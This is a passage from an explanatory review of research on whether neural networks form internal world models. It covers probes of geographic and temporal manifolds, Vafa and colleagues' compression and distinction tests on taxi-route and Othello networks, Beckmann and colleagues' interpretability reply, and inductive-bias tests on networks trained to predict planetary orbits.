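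With all twelve months and realistic scores, the vectors trace the same circle, plus smaller waves that repeat two or more times a year. Historical years don't repeat in a cycle, so their vectors form an open curve with ripples. Places vary in two dimensions, so their vectors form a curved sheet. Karkada and colleagues proved the results for months and years in word embeddings, and confirmed the pattern for American states numerically. They found similar shapes in large language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted such shapes directly to Llama-2's activations on Gurnee and Tegmark's data, and recovered structures for release dates and American places.

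The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a date from a curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and the approximation gets closer as the probe uses more waves. Doubling the number of waves roughly halves the theoretical limit on the squared error for a timeline, while halving it for a map takes four times as many waves.

The most surprising result was that the months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from their Wikipedia statistics. (They left out May in this test.) Words like "ski" and "beach" are also more common at certain times of year, and each month's associations with thousands of such words are enough to place it in the circle. In the same way, removing every sentence that mentions both Lyon and Marseille would probably do little to separate their vectors.

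### Whether an explanation debunks the map

A model's internal map can still be a map if it comes from counts of word pairs, so this theory does not settle the dispute in the sceptics' favour. A cartographer can draw an accurate map from a table of distances between towns. Text has these statistics because people live, travel and trade in a world with a geography, so a learner that compresses the statistics well will capture some of that geography. This is close to what Sutskever meant by calling text a projection of the world.

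The theory does undermine the inference that a model containing a map-like shape uses it as a map. A table of static vectors contains the shape but no mechanism that uses it. Mitchell raised this worry about maps in general. Such a map may also fail Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's test for a *learned* world model, because one can extract it from the input very simply, by looking up each word in a fixed table and averaging the vectors, although the table is itself learned from text.

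A toy example shows that statistics can also require a network to compute a position. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers on the steps of a walker that moves at random on a grid but has to reach a certain point after a fixed number of steps. The best prediction of the walker's future depends only on where it is and how many steps remain. No token gives the position, so the network has to add up the steps.

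After the first attention stage, a linear probe could read the position in all three versions of the task, and later layers turned the position into probabilities for the next step. Here, the need to predict the next step fully explains why the network has an internal map, and the network also uses that map. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes one step at a time, predicted equally well without representing the position in a separate stage. A network can therefore predict well without having an explicit map that researchers can find.

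Place names in a language model are a harder case, because a model can remember that Lyon is in France without working anything out.

### Relations stated in a sentence

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied positions that change from one sentence to the next. They gave a small Llama-3.2 model descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. After the researchers reduced the activations to three dimensions, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right" was very close to the vector for "diagonally above and to the right".

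The resemblance to a small model of three-dimensional space appears mostly after the activations are reduced to three dimensions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the sum of "above" and "right" scored 0.99 in three dimensions and 0.39 in the full activations. High scores are easier to get in three dimensions because vectors have fewer ways to differ. The probes' success is also unsurprising, because each sentence states the relation in words, and a static embedding of the word "above" would be enough to identify it.

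The researchers then added the direction for a relation to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The model named the intended relation in 74.3 per cent of cases. The rate was 100 per cent for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5 per cent for "behind". The researchers suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but that would not explain the low rate for "behind".

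This is causal evidence of the kind that Barenholtz's baseline can't address, but it is weaker than the Othello edits. A vector that only makes the model more likely to produce the word "above" would pass the test without moving anything in an internal space. In Othello-GPT, changing a disc also changed which other squares the model treated as legal, which the edit did not specify. An equivalent test would tell the model that a lamp is on the table, move the table with an edit, and check whether the lamp moves too.

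### What would distinguish a map from associations

Researchers could investigate Davis's question about distances in the same way, by checking consequences that an edit doesn't directly specify. They could shift a city's position in the activations 1,000 kilometres east, then ask the model about the city's distance from several other cities, its time zone and the direction of the nearest coast. If the model uses a map, the answers should all change to fit the new position. If the edit has only strengthened some associations, a few answers might change, but there is no reason to expect them to agree with each other.

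Barenholtz proposes a test that needs no edits, using cases where a thing's location or date differs from what its associations suggest. Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, is a good candidate. Its official language is French and its currency is the euro, so a model relying on associations should place it too close to Europe, while one with a map should place it next to Suriname in South America. A model could memorise one such exception, but a consistent advantage over static vectors on hundreds of them would be hard to explain by association alone.

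Testing models on invented places would rule out memorisation. If a prompt describes a new town 100 kilometres north of Lyon, the town's name does not appear in the training data, so a static embedding of it contains no useful information about where the town is. A model with a map should infer that the town is closer to Paris than Lyon is, and a probe trained on real cities should locate it roughly correctly. Different descriptions of the same location should also produce the same answers, which researchers have tested in detail on networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan.

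## Whether a model treats different routes to the same state alike

A taxi can get to the opposite corner of a block by driving north and then east, or east and then north. Either way, the same streets lead away from that corner and the same turns lead to the passenger's destination. A network that has learned the street map from lists of turns should therefore make the same predictions after either list. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The test needs no probe because it uses only the continuations that a network predicts are possible.

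### States and continuations

The test applies to any domain that a finite automaton can describe. A finite automaton is a formal machine with finite sets of states and symbols, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of the two. For the taxi, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. The symbols are compass directions such as "N" and "NW", plus one that ends the ride. An illegal move, such as "N" where no street leads north, puts the machine in a reject state that it can never leave. Othello also fits, since the position and the player to move determine which sequences of moves can legally follow.

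The current state contains everything that matters for the future, so the route to it is irrelevant. Vafa and colleagues use this to define success. Let $s$ be a sequence of moves, $q(s)$ the state it leads to, $L^W(q)$ the set of all legal continuations from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ the set of continuations that the network can generate after $s$. The network has recovered the automaton if, for every legal sequence,

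$$L^m(s) = L^W(q(s))$$

A continuation can have any length, but it is legal exactly when each of its moves is legal in turn. A network that always identified the legal next moves correctly would therefore meet the definition. But being right about the next move nearly all the time doesn't imply that a network has nearly recovered the automaton.

### A predictor that ignores the board

Vafa and colleagues show why with a simplified version of Connect-4. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board, but all its predictions are legal until a column fills up.

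With 1,000 rows, a column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 discs, which makes 1,001 possible heights. The share of states in which no column is full is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

The predictor is therefore completely right in more than 99 per cent of states. It would score almost perfectly on a test of single next moves.

Longer continuations can reveal differences between states that single moves miss. Suppose column 1 has room for four more discs on one board and three on another, and the other columns are empty on both. Any single move is legal on both boards, but four consecutive moves in column 1 are legal only on the first. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, guarantees that such a continuation exists for any two different states of an automaton with no redundant states. Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as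 the set of continuations that end at the first move that is legal from one state and illegal from the other. The continuations "1, 1, 1, 1" and "1, 2, 1, 1, 1" are on the boundary, but "1, 1, 1, 1, 2" is not because it continues one move past that point.

The boundary can be hard to find by chance. In one of the study's examples, the shortest continuation that separates two boards is four moves long, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves fail to separate them.

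### Compression and distinction

The researchers derived two tests from this. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and compares the network's boundary with the true one. Let $D_W$ be the continuations that are legal after the first sequence but not the second, and $B_W$ the ones among them that are on the boundary. Let $D_m$ and $B_m$ be the same sets according to the network. Then

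$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_W \cap D_m|}{|B_W|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D_W|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the network's predictions reflect, and precision is the share of differences in its predictions that are real. A network needs to do well on both tests. The Connect-4 predictor accepts everything after every sequence, so it gets a perfect score for compression and a recall of zero.

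A network gives every move at least a tiny probability, so the researchers counted a move as accepted only if its probability reached a threshold, mostly 1 per cent. To test compression, they sampled 30 continuations of the first sequence and checked the probability of each move in them when the same continuations followed the second sequence. If any move fell below the threshold, the pair failed.

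This rule is strict. If each of the 30 continuations has 70 moves, a pair involves 2,100 checks. A network that randomly fell below the threshold on one move in 3,000 would fail about half of all pairs. A low compression score therefore doesn't mean that the network treats a corner reached by two routes as two different places.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues matched the pickup and drop-off points of real 2014 taxi rides in Manhattan to a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination and a list of directions. One training set had 2.9 million shortest routes, another had 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly lengthened some streets to imitate traffic, and the third had 91 million random walks. For each set, they trained transformers from scratch and kept the one that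 did best on new rides. The chosen model had 89 million parameters for the shortest routes and 1.5 billion for each of the other two sets.

The networks did very well by ordinary measures. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes they produced for new pairs of origin and destination were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The networks did worse on the new tests.

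| Training routes | Legal next turns | Linear probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two networks' distinction scores partly reflect their training. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, so it would reject many legal continuations even if it represented every street correctly. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about chess, where a network trained on good games has no way to distinguish illegal moves from merely bad ones. The first two networks' poor compression scores are harder to attribute to training, since the best way onward from a corner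 does not depend on how the taxi got there.

The network trained on random walks almost never confused different states, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same state alike. Its compression score was 100 per cent when the researchers compared only the next move after each pair of routes, so the disagreements appeared only in later moves. The score also depended heavily on the threshold. These figures come from a smaller sample, so the second row differs slightly from the main result.

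| Threshold for accepting a move | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network's world model is incoherent at every threshold. This is true in that the network never passes every test, but at a threshold of 0.01 per cent it comes much closer than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests. Balogh and Jelasity object that any such threshold is ad hoc, which is one reason their chess study looked for illegal moves instead. They also cite a 1967 result that no learner can in general recover a language exactly from samples, even one that a finite automaton describes. They therefore require only that a network never make an illegal move, not that it accept every legal one.

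### The reconstructed map

To make the failures visible, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the intersections in their true places and generated routes between 6,400 random pairs. Their program drew the real streets wherever a route was legal. At the first illegal turn, it added a new street, choosing the one that let as much of the remaining route as possible fit the real map. It could not add streets longer than half a mile, or more than four streets leaving one intersection.

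In the map from the random-walk network, some streets ran over other streets, and some labelled north-west led east. The researchers wrote that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

A network with the right map might still make occasional slips. To test whether these could explain the result, the researchers took correct routes and changed the direction of a random move in 20 per cent of them, matching the network's share of invalid routes. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the network's was. This rules out isolated slips as the explanation, but not every kind of mistake that a network with a good map could make. If a driver with a perfect map loses track of where the taxi is, one error leads to several more, all of which seem plausible from where the driver thinks the taxi is. Such errors could distort a reconstructed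 map far more than the same number of random ones.

The random pairs were also harder than the networks' usual tests, as the study's appendix shows. The share of valid routes fell from over 95 per cent to between 65 and 80 per cent, depending on the network. But the maps were still incoherent when the researchers drew pairs from the training distribution instead.

### Detours

A driver who knows the streets can cope with a detour, so the researchers replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid rides fell from 99 per cent without detours to 69 per cent when detours made up 1 per cent of turns, and to 8 per cent when they made up 10 per cent. For the random-walk network, the share was still 97 per cent when half of all turns were detours, and 74 per cent when three-quarters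 were. The 74 per cent fell to 51 per cent when the detours were the legal turns to which the network assigned the lowest probability, rather than random ones.

These results matter more than the reconstructed maps because they show a practical drawback. They also match the compression and distinction scores, on which the random-walk network was far ahead. The most natural explanation is that random walks contain many odd turns, while shortest routes contain none and so give a network no examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn.

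### Othello and seating puzzles

The researchers also tested the two Othello networks that Li's group had released. Both had done well on the usual measures, but their results on the new tests differed sharply.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

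When random legal moves replaced 10 per cent of the networks' choices, the synthetic network still produced legal games 97 per cent of the time, while the championship network did so 5 per cent of the time. This fits the poor results Nanda's group had when it tried to edit the championship network's board. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the championship network, because the test positions came from random games, which are very different from expert play. The synthetic network's success is also limited, because most of the test positions were probably openings. Each position had to occur in at least two of 1,000 random games, and random games soon diverge.

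The synthetic result shows that a transformer trained only to predict the next move can pass this standard almost perfectly. It also shows that passing it doesn't require a compact procedure, since the same kind of network appears to compute its board with many local rules.

The last application gave a seating puzzle to large language models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3, which are now several generations old. Three people sit in three seats. Each statement narrows down the possible arrangements, and the state is the set that remains. For example, "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave the same single arrangement as "C is in seat 3" and "A is two seats away from C". A consistent model should accept the same further statements in both cases.

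GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the highest compression score of the eight models, at 0.53, and no model had a distinction recall above 0.57. The rule was strict here too, because a model failed if it gave different verdicts on any of five further statements. If its errors were independent, a model that judged 84 per cent of statements correctly would score about 0.21. That accuracy would still be poor for a model that solved every complete puzzle, but it would show a considerable grasp of the seating.

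MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science summarised the study in November 2024 as a finding about "even the best-performing large language models". However, most of the evidence came from small networks trained only on turns or Othello moves, and the study tested large language models on only one type of puzzle.

### Looking for the map inside the network

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas published a detailed reply, *World Modeling in Transformers*. They argue that behaviour underdetermines mechanism, because different internal causes can produce the same outputs. A network that draws a tangled map may contain a tangled map, or it may contain an accurate map but track its position poorly. Analysing the routes alone cannot reliably distinguish these cases, so Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the random-walk network.

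For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave a direction in the network's activation space. They then located the taxi on a new ride by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At the best layer, this method identified 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

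They then tested whether the network uses these directions, by "teleporting" the taxi.

1. They chose two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the same destination but need different moves to get there.
2. They gave the network a ride that ended at X.
3. At the eleventh of 48 layers, they subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the direction for T.
4. They checked whether the network's top choice was now the move that leads from T to the destination.

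The edit worked in 93 per cent of a sample of 200 such cases. The network never made that move without an edit, and made it 8 per cent of the time after an edit with random intersections. For 94 per cent of the intersections that the researchers could test across the map, the edit worked more than half the time.

A map needs streets as well as places, so the researchers also tested whether the network represented the connections between intersections. They trained probes to predict which intersection a given move would lead to, then tested them at intersections the probes had not seen. The probes picked the right one out of 4,516 candidates 89.2 per cent of the time. In a second test, the researchers added an intersection's direction to an otherwise neutral prompt, supplied a move, and checked which intersection's direction became more active. It was the correct neighbour for 76.6 per cent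 of streets. Random guessing would be right far less than 1 per cent of the time in either test. But the results leave more room for error in the streets than in the intersections, and an edit gave much more direct evidence that the network uses its position than that it uses the connections between places.

The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pair of directions that encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled that way, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a distant destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Picking legal turns is therefore a separate ability from picking useful ones in this network.

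### How overlapping directions cause errors

If the network has a good map, something else must cause its illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues attribute them to superposition. The network represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a 1,600-dimensional space, and most of the variation among those directions fits in 244 dimensions. The directions therefore have to overlap, so a signal for one intersection also partly activates others.

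A two-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose corner A has the direction (1, 0) and corner B has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The reading for each corner is the dot product of its direction and the activations. Suppose the taxi is at A and other activity adds (0, 2) to the signal.

| Signal for A | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | (5, 2) | 5.0 | 4.6 |
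| Weak | (2, 2) | 2.0 | 2.8 |

When the signal for the taxi's true location, A, is weak, noise makes the signal for B stronger, and the network may choose a turn that exists only at B. If the signal for A were strong, the network would correctly place the taxi there despite the same amount of noise.

Most such errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. If the network mistakes one of these intersections for another, its next move is still legal. It also keeps information about recent positions and can use it to recover. When the researchers erased all past positions from the network's activations, they could identify the current intersection only 15 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent when they left the last six in place.

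The random pairs in the map experiment made serious errors more likely. Their origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Random walks in training could be just as long, but the taxi was rarely still far from its destination late in the ride. Situations in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination made up 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of the test rides. These situations accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal moves, and the signal for the taxi's true position was unusually weak in them.

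Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by repairing the activations just before an illegal move. Clearing the noise or restoring the signal removed much of the probability the network gave to illegal moves, while random edits of the same size did not. This is good evidence that a degraded position signal caused the errors. The evidence that overlap between corners caused them is more mixed. In about half of the illegal moves, the network either confused the true corner with one whose direction overlapped with it, or identified the corner correctly while other active corners still promoted an illegal turn. In another 29 per cent, the strongest wrong corner had almost no overlap with the true one, and the researchers say that such cases go beyond superposition. That share rose to 49 per cent on the detour test.

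### What the compression score measures

The reply's most persuasive result concerns compression. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, 94 of which had failed the compression test. For every pair, even those that had failed, they could identify the correct intersection from the network's activations at the end of both routes. The network therefore represented the two routes as ending in the same place. This agrees with the perfect score Vafa and colleagues found when they compared only the next move.

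The disagreements arose later, as the continuations took the taxi into areas that were difficult for the network. To show this, the researchers kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. Illegal moves were about 150 times as frequent at the longer distance. Part of the drop in score would occur even if the network were equally reliable throughout, because a more distant destination requires a longer continuation, which has more chances to fall below the threshold.

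High compression scores can also mislead. Early in training, a smaller network scored 0.40 on compression even though more than 98 per cent of its rides contained at least one illegal move, presumably because it gave similar wrong answers after both routes. The Connect-4 predictor's perfect score had the same weakness, which is why Vafa and colleagues paired compression with distinction.

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should fix them. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the taxi's true intersection after every move. The last column shows the resulting improvement as a fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

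| Test | Original | With position reinforced | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides between random pairs without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Arrival despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The explanation accounts for most of the trouble on ordinary rides between distant places, but most of the gap remains for detours and compression. Some of that gap may be due to the method, because the edit used one fixed strength at one layer and left the noise in place. A network can also fail a detour by making only legal moves but stopping in the wrong place. Even so, nobody has yet shown that this network would behave consistently if it always tracked its position correctly.

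### The networks that the reply does not rescue

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the networks trained on shortest routes and found much weaker maps.

| Measurement | Shortest routes | Shortest, with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections for which teleporting usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
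| Next intersection predicted correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Arrival despite detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The first network does contain information about where the taxi is, despite the figure of 12.7 per cent. That figure comes from comparing activations with each intersection's average, and a trained linear probe identified the position 92.3 per cent of the time in the same network. But teleporting along the probe's directions worked less often than along the averages, at 20.5 against 35.5 per cent, so the probe's success is little evidence of what the network uses. For these two networks, the internal evidence mostly supports what Vafa and colleagues had inferred from behaviour. The networks seem to represent roughly which way the destination lies, but to have only a poor map of the streets in between.

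A smaller experiment also suggests that the routes used in training are decisive. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on four-by-four grids. The squares had new names in every sequence, so each network had to infer the layout from the walk it was given. One network learned to continue random walks, and another learned to find the shortest path after a walk that visited every square once.

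The researchers erased the activations at all past direction words at different layers. From the eighth of 12 layers onwards, this did not harm the first network's performance, which suggests that it had already combined the directions into a position. The second network depended on the direction words at every layer. When tested on five-by-five grids, it found only 3.6 per cent of paths from one edge to the opposite one. The first network predicted 98.3 per cent of steps correctly on grids of that size. The networks differed in both task and training data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. But further training on random walks improved the second network's results without changing its basic method.

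More training also improves reliability. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same random walks, with six passes through the data instead of the one Vafa and colleagues used. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the version with ordinary training identified intersections about as well as the large network but placed the taxi at the wrong corner a third as often, and it reached its destination despite detours 77.5 per cent of the time. Its compression score was no better, at 0.523, though Teoh and colleagues had reported 0.65 for their network and 0.71 for a version that also learned to predict its own next activations. Such differences are a reason not to compare compression scores across studies. The taxi data have still become a benchmark for new training methods, such as the one in *Toward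 Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026).

### Whether an accurate map is enough

The random-walk network still fails by Vafa and colleagues' definition, which judges recovery by the continuations a network accepts. Its errors count even if they come from misreading an accurate map. The reply does refute the inference from inconsistent behaviour to an incoherent internal map. Vafa and colleagues made that inference when they presented the reconstructed map as a picture of the network's underlying world model, and for the random-walk network it was probably a mistake.

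Beckmann and colleagues prefer to ask which abilities a network has, rather than whether it has a world model. They also argue that the random-walk network meets two conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation: its structure matches the world, and it exploits that match. A network can meet both conditions and still navigate badly. Someone who relies on it for directions therefore has good reason to prefer the behavioural standard, but for an engineer trying to fix it, whether the streets are missing or the position signal is weak matters a great deal.

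Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a response yet. Vafa gave a talk in March, six months before the reply. Its abstract, in the University of Waterloo's *Testing AI’s Implicit World Models* (2026), lists three notions of an implicit world model, ranging from definitions based on formal languages to behavioural criteria. This suggests that Vafa doesn't regard the automaton test as the only standard, but all three notions may still concern what a model does rather than how it does it.

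Further training could help settle the disagreement. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding rides of the kind the network fails on, where the destination is still far away after many moves. These rides could all avoid one part of Manhattan. A network that already has an accurate map and only needs to track its position more reliably should then improve in that part too, while one that has to relearn the streets for each kind of ride should improve mainly where the new rides went.

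## Whether predicting orbits teaches a network the laws of motion

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions very accurately but applied to nothing else. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with masses and forces. His laws did little to improve short-term predictions of a planet's position, but they also cover pendulums, cannonballs and rockets.

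The consistency tests on taxi routes and Othello games would not distinguish a network that can only predict orbits, as Kepler could, from one that has learned the laws of motion, as Newton did, because they cover only the task the network was trained for. Summarising a follow-up study, Vafa (2025) wrote, "Predictions apply to one task. World models generalize to many". The follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tests how a trained network handles a new task with only a few examples.

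### Inductive bias

Suppose a learner sees that 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6. It will probably infer doubling and answer 8 for 4, but infinitely many other functions fit the three examples. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to choose when limited data fit many. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no learner beats any other on average if every function is equally likely to be the true one, so a learner can do well on some problems only by favouring certain functions.

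Vafa's group argues that a network with a world model should favour functions that depend only on the state. Their test has four steps.

1. They choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input.
2. They invent many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means that they continue its training on the new outputs.
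4. They compare the copies' predictions on other inputs.

They call this an inductive bias probe. Probes usually read a network's activations, but this one retrains the whole network. Because a small dataset is consistent with several answers, there is no single correct one to score against, so the test measures which inputs the network treats alike.

A simple example is a counter that starts on the first square of a two-square strip. The state is the counter's current square. The inputs are four lists of moves, and the researcher labels two of them, "stay" as red and "right, stay" as blue. The table shows how three learners might label all four lists.

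| Moves | Square | Learner that goes by square | Learner that goes by length of list | Learner that copies the label of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | First | Red | Red | Red |
| right, left | First | Red | Blue | Red |
| right | Second | Blue | Red | Red |
| right, stay | Second | Blue | Blue | Red |
| *Respecting state* | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *Distinguishing state* | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last two rows are the test's two measures, averaged over all four ways of colouring the two labelled lists. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state of input $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the network's prediction for it after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. Then

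$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

Even the ideal learner scores only 0.5 on the second measure, because two squares with random colours match half the time. The researchers rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. As with compression and distinction, a learner must do well on both measures.

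States in physics are continuous, so the researchers replace "same" and "different" with distances. For each pair of inputs, they measure how far apart the network's two predictions are and compare that with the distance between the predictions of an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state.

### Ten million solar systems

The group simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star 0.5 to 5 times as heavy as the Sun. The network's input was a list of positions, recorded every week in half the systems and every six months in the rest. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. The data came to 20 billion tokens, and they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token.

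On new systems, the network's R-squared was above 0.9999. A high score is easy to get here because planets don't move far between observations. Based on the study's error figures, a rule that repeats the last position would score over 0.998, measured against each orbit's average position. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's, and the network could continue orbits accurately for 100 steps.

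To test the network's inductive bias, the researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with outputs that were linear functions of the state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). After fine-tuning, the network often made similar predictions for orbits whose states were far apart, and very different predictions for orbits whose states were close.

### Force predictions that follow no law

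The researchers then asked for a quantity from Newton's theory, the gravitational force on a planet. Its magnitude is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ the star's mass, $r$ the distance between them and $G$ a constant. They fine-tuned the network on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the model on the force magnitudes in thousands of systems with one planet each. They then analyzed the model's predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples, which they called galaxies.

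| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\big/\left(\frac{1}{r}+m_2\right)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it used the oracle's predictions, so the method can find the law when the predictions follow it.

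The experiment is good evidence that the network's force predictions don't obey Newton's law, but not for the paper's conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five samples are random draws from one test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The formulas more likely differ because no short formula fits the predictions. The second formula is almost constant when masses are in units of the Sun's mass, as they are in the simulation.

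The force is also an awkward quantity to ask for, because it depends on the planet's own mass. The planet's acceleration, $F/m_1 = Gm_2/r^2$, doesn't, so a planet twice as heavy would follow practically the same orbit. Representing planets' masses would therefore barely help a network predict orbits, and the network has almost no way to infer them. To partly allow for this, the researchers rescaled the forces in our solar system so that the masses dropped out, and in the larger experiment they supplied two true forces from every test system.

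They also trained another network on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose paths do reveal both masses. Symbolic regression then gave a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$. Like Newton's force, this grows with one of the masses and weakens with distance. But when the distance doubles from 10 units to 20, Newton's force falls to a quarter, while this one falls by a factor of about 22,000. So missing information about the masses isn't the only reason for the failure.

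### Three language models from 2025

The paper's appendix describes a similar test of three large language models from mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the force magnitude at ten of them, and had to predict the magnitude at the rest. The prompt did not say that these magnitudes were forces.

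The example prompt contained the pattern the models needed to find. Multiplying each position's label by its squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212 for both labelled positions shown, as an inverse-square law requires. Most of the models' answers were still poor. Symbolic regression gave a force proportional to $m_1$ for o3 and Gemini, and to $1/(m_2-0.50)$ for Claude.

Those formulas are weak evidence because the test used only five solar systems, and the force varied far more between systems than within most of them. A formula that contains one mass and no distance can therefore fit much of the data even if a model's answers do depend on distance. The poor predictions are better evidence, but they come from one small test of models that newer ones have replaced.

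### A strip of squares, and Othello again

Vafa's group also ran the inductive bias test on networks trained on Othello and on a longer version of the strip, with up to five squares. They compared each network with an untrained one of the same design that they fine-tuned in the same way. The table includes the transformer and the LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

| Network | Five squares: respecting / distinguishing | Othello: respecting / distinguishing |
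|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 / 0.742 | 0.708 / 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 / 0.677 | 0.703 / 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 / 0.718 | 0.438 / 0.681 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 / 0.921 | 0.563 / 0.610 |

The pretrained networks scored well on strips of two squares and worse on longer strips. On Othello, the pretrained transformer did no better than the untrained one at respecting state and clearly worse at distinguishing it. Yet its top choice of move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, and the similar network from Li's group had scored almost perfectly on the consistency tests. The paper concludes that these networks "don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks".

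The test may be too harsh to support this conclusion. It gives each board a random label, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as two boards with nothing in common. A learner that represented every disc correctly, but was biased toward giving similar boards similar labels, would often treat such boards as the same and score lower on distinguishing states. Similar boards were common in the test because all its games used the same ten opening moves in different orders. The paper's general method can account for such a bias by restricting which functions count as plausible, but the Othello version allows every function.

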